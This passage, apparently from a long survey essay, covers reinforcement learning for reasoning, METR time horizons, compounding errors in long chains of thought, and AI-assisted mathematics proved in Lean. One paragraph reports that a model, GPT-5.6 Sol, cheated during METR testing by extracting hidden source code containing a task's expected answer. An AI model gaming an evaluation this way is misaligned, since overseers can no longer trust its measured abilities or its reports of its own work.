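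Results also differ for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to use tools and found that its lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the crossing pattern. Training on worked examples from the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same growing lead on four benchmarks and investigates its source. The researchers put both models in identical situations and scored their next action. The trained model did better in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in a navigation game. After a deliberate mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained model had mainly learned to recover from errors, and its advantage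 shrank or vanished when only a few turns were allowed.

The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own. Yet whole successful runs were around 10^99 times as likely under the trained model, based on the study's average log-likelihood ratio of 228. Much of that difference may reflect wording, since the ratio counts every token of reasoning. Still, if a base model can take every step of a solution but would almost never put them together, no practical number of samples will produce the solution, so for a user the trained model's ability is new.

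Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the argument. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because the papers measured different things.

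Yue and colleagues therefore seem right about standard RLVR on single-answer mathematics problems, but their conclusion doesn't hold for RLVR in general. Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The leading laboratories don't publish comparable curves for their models.

### Training during the search

RLVR normally prepares a model for many future problems. Researchers can also run it on one unsolved problem, so that the model learns from its failed attempts as it searches. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, call their version TTT-Discover. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step, and each run cost about $500.

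Two changes adapt the training to discovery, where one excellent answer is worth more than a good average. The first weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the weighting favors the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 8, 9 and 10. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.70, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.82, reinforcing three of them. With β = 2, the new weighting gives advantages of −1.00, −0.94, −0.53 and 2.47, reinforcing only the best.

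The other change is to start new attempts from earlier solutions. The system picks the stored solution with the highest value of

Q + cP√(1 + T) / (1 + n),

where Q is the best score reached from that solution, P is larger for solutions that rank higher, n is how often the system has already built on it, T is the total number of such expansions and c is a constant. The second term keeps promising but neglected solutions in play.

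| Problem (better direction) | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Chip program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

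TTT-Discover's improvement on the Erdős problem was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without training also beat AlphaEvolve, and achieved more than a third of that improvement. The chip program, which performs a matrix operation used in predicting protein structures, is stronger evidence that training helps. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on a second autocorrelation inequality, and on another chip task it was not significantly better than the best human entry.

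Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the best running time for the chip program again:

| Training during the search | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's weighting | yes | 1,203 |
| Ordinary average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| None | yes | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's weighting | no | 5,274 |
| None | no | 5,352 |

Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch, and ordinary reinforcement learning was barely better than no training. Building on earlier solutions helped a great deal even without training, but only combining the two beat the best human time of 1,371.

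Two months earlier, *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) had combined GRPO with an AlphaEvolve-style search, using much smaller models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best circle packing scored 2.52 after 200 steps with training and 2.25 after 600 steps without it. An 8-billion-parameter model slightly improved two published records, although it started from AlphaEvolve's solution for one of them. Training this larger model made almost no difference to circle packing, perhaps because the search was already so close to the best known value.

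The small model also seems to have learned something general about improving programs. After training on circle packing, it did better on problems it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for correctly formatted edits. This produced no such benefit on the one problem they tested, so the model is unlikely to have learned only the format. Such training is a limited case of learning from experience after deployment.

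The cost can be even lower than $500. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) matched TTT-Discover's circle-packing result with an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor, in runs of about 32 hours. A bigger restriction than cost is that these methods, like FunSearch, still can't handle problems whose answers are simply right or wrong.

### How much a long attempt teaches

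In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. During pre-training, every token gives the model a correction. In RLVR, a model may write 16,000 tokens and get back a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, each result carries about 0.011 bits on average.

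Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute improved their scores. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord also thought that much of the benefit of this training came from letting models use longer chains of thought, which use more compute every time the model answers.

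The early gains nevertheless required little extra compute, because laboratories had started with so little reinforcement learning. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A tenfold increase from that level would raise total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about eight. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so laboratories could not keep making such increases for long without greatly raising the total. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5.

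Results that laboratories have reported since then fit the shape of Ord's curve. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the reinforcement learning of its MAI-Thinking-1 model as a steady "log-linear" climb over many thousands of steps, and Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported the same pattern. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The steady climb suggests that training does not stall early, but each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

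Nobody knows at what point more of this training stops improving performance. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves, one log-linear and one that levels off, to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350. Performance kept rising in one run and began to level off in the other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not identify a ceiling within the range of compute it tested.

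Overall scores on Epoch AI's index were still rising a year after Ord wrote, without the slowdown his argument implies. This doesn't refute his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, because laboratories don't say how much of the gain came from it. His calculation, like the scaling law for pre-training, assumes that the method stays the same.

The argument about information is also in tension with the claim that RLVR only sharpens abilities a model already has. Picking one strategy out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits, so a model that already has the right strategy can learn to prefer it from very few attempts. Low information is a much bigger obstacle if training has to build an ability from nothing. A graded score, such as a running time or the share of tests passed, can carry more than one bit, which may be why the puzzle experiment succeeded only after a warm-up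 on partial scores.

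## Long chains of reasoning and the errors that build up in them

A longer chain of thought lets a model do more work on a problem, but it also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. LeCun argues that these mistakes build up until long answers are almost always wrong. If nothing can prevent this, it is a strong argument for claim C (that LLMs cannot reach human-level general ability without a different architecture), because most valuable work takes many steps.

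### What written steps add

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. A layer does many calculations at once, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another, and that number is the same for easy and hard questions.

When a model writes down a partial result and reads it back, it can process that result through all its layers again. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 100,000 layers of calculation in sequence, instead of 100.

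Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a question lists 500 swaps, each between two cups. A model can write down where the ball is after each swap, and each step is trivial. If it answers without writing these steps, it has to combine all 500 swaps within its fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer as the input grows.

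| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations can handle |
| About log n | Slightly more, but nothing beyond a program whose memory grows as log n |
| Proportional to n | Any task of tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

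The proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly as the input gets longer. The last two rows also need a small change to how the network rescales numbers between layers. Nobody has proved that a transformer can't solve the cup problem without written steps, but most experts believe the conjecture that implies it can't. The theorems describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. Even so, they remove one possible reason for claim C, because a transformer allowed to write enough steps has no built-in limits on serial reasoning beyond those of ordinary computers.

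A model can also do more in one pass than people expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model by telling it to give its answer as the first token. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups, each depending on the last, without an error, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. But Astra solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKens (a similar number puzzle), which usually take many deductions that build on each other.

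Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, although the numbers carry no information. They give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel but no extra layers.

### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

LeCun's argument, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states it, is that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

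(1 − e)^n.

If the error rate e is 1% per step, an answer of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. One of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 tries. By the same formula, a chain of thought of 16,000 tokens needs an error rate below 0.0043% per token to have an even chance of success. Models often get the right answer after chains of that length, so either their error rate is very low or most errors don't spoil the answer.

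The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that no error is ever repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal version of the argument, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. But later steps in a chain of thought can correct earlier ones. For example, a model may substitute its answer back into an equation and try again if the two sides differ.

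Suppose a check after each step catches and corrects a share c of the errors. The error rate that counts is then e(1 − c). With e still at 1%:

| Share of errors caught at once | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Success still falls toward zero eventually, because an error that gets past the check stays forever. The picture changes if the model can find an error later. Let a chain that has gone wrong return to the right track with probability r at each step. In the long run the chance of being on track is

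r / (e + r),

which doesn't depend on the number of steps. With e = 1% and r = 10%, it is 91% after 100 steps and still 91% after 1,000. Even if r is only 1%, the chance levels off at 50%.

Real work involves both errors that can be corrected and errors that can't. A slip in algebra remains on the page for the model to find, while an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back. Correction also depends on how reliable the check is. A proof checker catches nearly all errors, but a model that rereads its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes random slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, from systematic errors such as gaps in knowledge, which recur. Rereading and repeated attempts help mainly with random slips.

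One error can also make later errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models which had to write out a whole product often got its last digit wrong, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so the earlier digits should make no difference. One explanation is that an LLM continues text in the manner in which it began, so wrong digits are more likely to be followed by other wrong digits.

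*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how errors build up. The error rate at step t is q(1 + k)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history and k is the effect of earlier mistakes. If q is 0.1% and k is 1%, the rate is 0.27% by step 100 and 14% by step 500. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, and it leaves out the correction of mistakes. Still, it offers one explanation for why agents often do better after someone clears old failures from their input.

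LeCun's formula is therefore mathematically correct, but the process it describes may not resemble what models do. Measurements are needed to show how much the two differ.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, started from the observation that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step, which is roughly what LeCun would expect.

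METR has skilled people do each task under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent built on the model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

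Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May the newest models were too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

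METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks that AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If the chance of an error were the same for every minute of human work, a model with a 50% time horizon of h minutes would have an error rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/h) per minute. The table converts each horizon to this rate, counting a work week as 40 hours.

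| Model | 50% time horizon | Implied errors per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 0.03% |

On this crude measure, the error rate fell about 550-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, though part of the fall came from improvements in the agents' software rather than in the LLMs. The argument from (1 − e)^n sets a firm limit only if e can't fall much further, and so far it has kept falling. All these models write one token at a time, which is the feature LeCun blames.

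A constant error rate also doesn't fit the data. It would put GPT-5's 80% horizon, the length of task it finishes 80% of the time, at 44 minutes, but tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the measured figure was 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant rate predicts. It also did better on long ones, at least according to METR's curve, which gives it a 23% chance of finishing a ten-hour task, compared with 5% under a constant rate.

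In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If random slips caused most failures, it would have had both successes and failures on nearly all of these tasks. The results suggest that many of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do at all, even with more careful execution.

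### How far to trust the horizons

The trend in these figures is more reliable than any single one. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even after METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that took eight hours or more, they made up only 31 of the 228 tasks. METR (2026) also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that change came from a few machine-learning research tasks.

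The human times are uncertain too. METR uses expert estimates for tasks without valid timings, which made up 29% of the old suite, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

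However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not explain the increases in the horizon since GPT-5.

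Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

The horizons also apply to only one kind of work. In January, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on the companies' own work. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long as his.

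That gap is large, but Naam's comparison probably overstates it. METR had not measured those models' horizons, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, no model can reach 80% at any length. Still, someone who wants to hand over a day's work without checking the result needs far more than an even chance of success, and the models are much further from that than the 50% figures suggest.

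Written reasoning and tools account for much of a model's horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at about 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer immediately, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The Astra figure is a rough guess because too few of the test questions were hard enough. To make up for this, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without those sets, the same method gives 2.5 hours. The tasks differ from METR's, but the gap between half an hour and a work week gives some idea of how much written reasoning and tools add.

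### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the most widely discussed evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size N they could increase at will, with a program that checked every move:

- Tower of Hanoi: move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
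- Checker jumping: make two groups of checkers on a line change places by sliding and jumping.
- River crossing: ferry N pairs of people across a river in a small boat, where nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is present.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target.

The 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with versions that answer without a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

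The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, even with plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only imitate reasoning.

The main reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author, Alex Lawsen, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi has 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write at most about 64,000. On this estimate, no model could have listed the solution for 13 disks or more.

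But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves and only a few thousand tokens. That is too short for output limits to explain the failures, but compounding errors can explain them. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it solves 7 disks 53% of the time, 8 disks 28%, 9 disks 8% and 10 disks 0.6%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse.

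The second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three, but the test counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. This was a clear mistake by Apple's team, but the models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

The reply also reported that several models could solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when allowed to write a program that prints the moves. The program is short and appears in many textbooks, so writing it takes little ingenuity. Still, the result shows that the models could produce the correct method and that they failed at carrying it out move by move for hundreds of moves.

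The reply attributes some of the early stopping to the models accounting for their output limits. That explanation fits the largest towers better than the river crossings, whose solvable versions need at most about a dozen trips. The models of 2025 did stop early on some puzzles, and they couldn't reliably follow a known procedure for hundreds of steps without tools. But Apple's data don't support the stronger conclusion that reasoning models have a fundamental limit at some level of complexity.

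Models that could list the 31 correct moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 crossings. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a river crossing requires looking ahead and sometimes bringing people back. The error rate per step, e, depends heavily on the kind of step, so no single value describes a model.

Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a small OpenAI model had solved a much larger Tower of Hanoi, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves, with no mistakes in the final sequence. Their software prompted the model for one move at a time and repeated each prompt until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

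Voting works so well here because it reduces errors at every step, not only at the end. Suppose the model is wrong once in 500 requests and a move is chosen once it leads by three votes. Even if the wrong answers always agree, a wrong move wins with a probability of about (0.002/0.998)³, or once in 124 million moves. The system then solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time, whereas with a single attempt at each move it would almost certainly fail. This is evidence that an LLM-based system can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't show that the system can find one, because people supplied the rule for choosing moves and divided the task into steps.

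Newer models can also do some planning of this sort without writing out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, Astra solved 70% of problems in the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi but with balls on pegs, and GPT-5.5 solved 37%. When allowed to reason first, Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Problems with small changes

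A model may write a long, correct solution because it has seen a nearly identical problem before. To test for this, researchers alter problems that models already solve. The idea, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) explains, is that a model that understands a problem should still solve it after the wording or names change.

Kaixuan Huang and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics and made two versions of each, one that the original method still solved and one with a small edit that made that method fail. On the second version, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 13 for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the drop occurred because the edited problems were often harder. But the models also used the original method on problems where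 it no longer worked, as one would expect if they had partly memorised which method goes with which kind of question.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that many leading systems "collapse under minor rephrasings", but the benchmark it cites is from 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use.

More recent work looks at individual problems instead of averages. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes only problems that a model solves every time and tests seven kinds of change to them, including new names, typing errors, irrelevant details and an added premise that makes the problem impossible. It labels the model's success "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points under the worst change and "spurious" if it falls by 25 or more. The models tested include several small ones and gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025.

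This definition can make a model look more brittle than it is. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem 90% of the time, so the changes make no difference, and gets eight attempts at each version. It has a 43% chance of solving the original all eight times, which would qualify the problem for the test. It then has a 76% chance of failing at least two of the eight attempts on at least one of the seven altered versions, and the problem would count as spurious. A fair test needs many attempts per version, or a fresh set of attempts at the original for comparison.

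People are sensitive to such changes too. *Brittlebench* (2026) cites research in which distractions related to the meaning of a task hurt people's reasoning more than visual ones did. A drop in a model's score is therefore weak evidence of a defect specific to models unless people do better on the same altered problems. Of these tests, the ones that add contradictions are the most useful in practice, because working agents often get impossible requests, and an agent that doesn't notice will produce a long, confident and worthless answer.

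## Machine-checked proof and the mathematics results of 2026

One false step invalidates a proof, so if errors build up the way LeCun argues, long proofs should be among the tasks LLMs do worst. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines of code. To have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake, a model would have to average no more than about one error per 25 million lines. A model can make far more errors than that and still finish the proof, because Lean, the proof checker, finds the bad lines and the model can try again.

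### How a model works with Lean

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using the language. Mathlib holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked, so a new proof can build on it. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
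  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. The next two use the definition of "even" to write a as x + x and b as y + y. The last line gives x + y as half of the sum and calls omega, a built-in routine for simple arithmetic, to confirm it. If a model had given x times y instead, Lean would have rejected that line and reported what it could not prove.

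A typical proving system uses such messages in a loop:

1. The model splits the theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, that together imply it.
2. It writes a Lean proof of each lemma.
3. Lean checks the proofs and returns an error message for each step it can't accept.
4. The model rewrites the failed steps, or splits a stubborn lemma further, and sends the result back.

Unlike AlphaEvolve's evaluators, Lean doesn't score how close a failed proof is to being correct, and a proof with one gap may be missing the only hard part. But Lean shows exactly where a proof fails, and a proved lemma stays proved even if the rest of the proof fails, so a model can build a long proof piece by piece. The model still has to choose lemmas that help prove the theorem, because Lean accepts any correctly proved lemma, whether or not it is useful.

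Proofs can also establish claims that scores can't. A program can count the spheres in one arrangement, but it can't test infinitely many cases one by one. A proof that covers all of them is finite, so Lean can check it.

A model can also write its proof in ordinary prose and then translate it into Lean. In that case Lean checks the result but doesn't guide the search. Announcements often leave it unclear which method the model used.

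### What a Lean check establishes

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about an AI-generated Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in words?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that exact statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

It is easy to make a mistake when stating a theorem in Lean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The same statement about Lean's natural numbers is false, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots that in seconds, but statements that rely on many definitions are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard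 had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

A Lean proof also may not match the accompanying written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two differ in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In such cases, Lean can verify the theorem without verifying the written argument.

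### Results built on a human plan

In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture concerns functions that move each point of space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volume near a point, and wherever it isn't zero, the function can be undone nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial function undoes the original everywhere. For example, the function that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the one that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

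Alpöge's counterexample is in three dimensions, as *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) explains. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged extends it to every higher dimension. Such a result is easy to check once found. A computer can calculate the determinant, and two points that the function sends to the same place would prove that it has no inverse.

In September, OpenAI announced a much longer result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reports that it can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing, and the written solution is 166 pages long.

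The plan came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it in recent years. Tao (2026) describes how it works. A mathematician starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slower motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple takes over, and then a finer ripple grows and takes over in the same way. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time.

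Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been extending the same plan with help from several LLMs. They dispute OpenAI's account of who contributed what. On 20 November they announced a stronger result that needs no external force.

### Results from a prompt

Some of the year's other results involved much less human direction. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had reached a lesser result on the same subject. Claude wrote a paper on the result, recommended that a human number theorist check it, and worked with a staff member on a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

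On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, about 6% of the original 4,000 problems were fully solved. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. At that price, the Navier–Stokes budget would have paid for at least 15,000 such results.

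The manuscripts were prose papers, and only about 45% came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research of this kind.

The most surprising manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For more than a century, mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros in most of a vertical strip. The model proved there are none with a real part above 7/8. As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

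Later that month, two laboratories refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a program must set n switches on or off to meet a list of conditions. Each condition consists of three switch settings and is met if at least one of them holds. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, which is still around 10^117 steps for 1,000 switches. Under the hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, some number c greater than 1 for which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in cⁿ steps.

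The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than n. For any c above 1, however close, they eventually need fewer than cⁿ steps, so the hypothesis is false for every c. With c = 1.01, for instance, cⁿ is only about 20,000 for 1,000 switches, although the new algorithms may need fewer than cⁿ steps only when n is far larger. This doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than every cⁿ and still be slower than every fixed power of n. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

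OpenAI released its refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. In late November, Anthropic also proved a result that computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP (Herbst, *167 Years, Then a Week*, 2026).

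### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this gives the best possible control over the count of primes. For primes below 10²⁴, the error in the count is at most very roughly 10²¹ under OpenAI's October result and roughly 10¹² under the Riemann hypothesis.

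Mathematicians had long ago proved an easier version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts points by constructing a non-zero polynomial of degree d that has a zero repeated m times at each point. Such a polynomial has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d/m points. The argument works well because m can be large. But it uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no useful derivative, so nobody could carry the method over to them.

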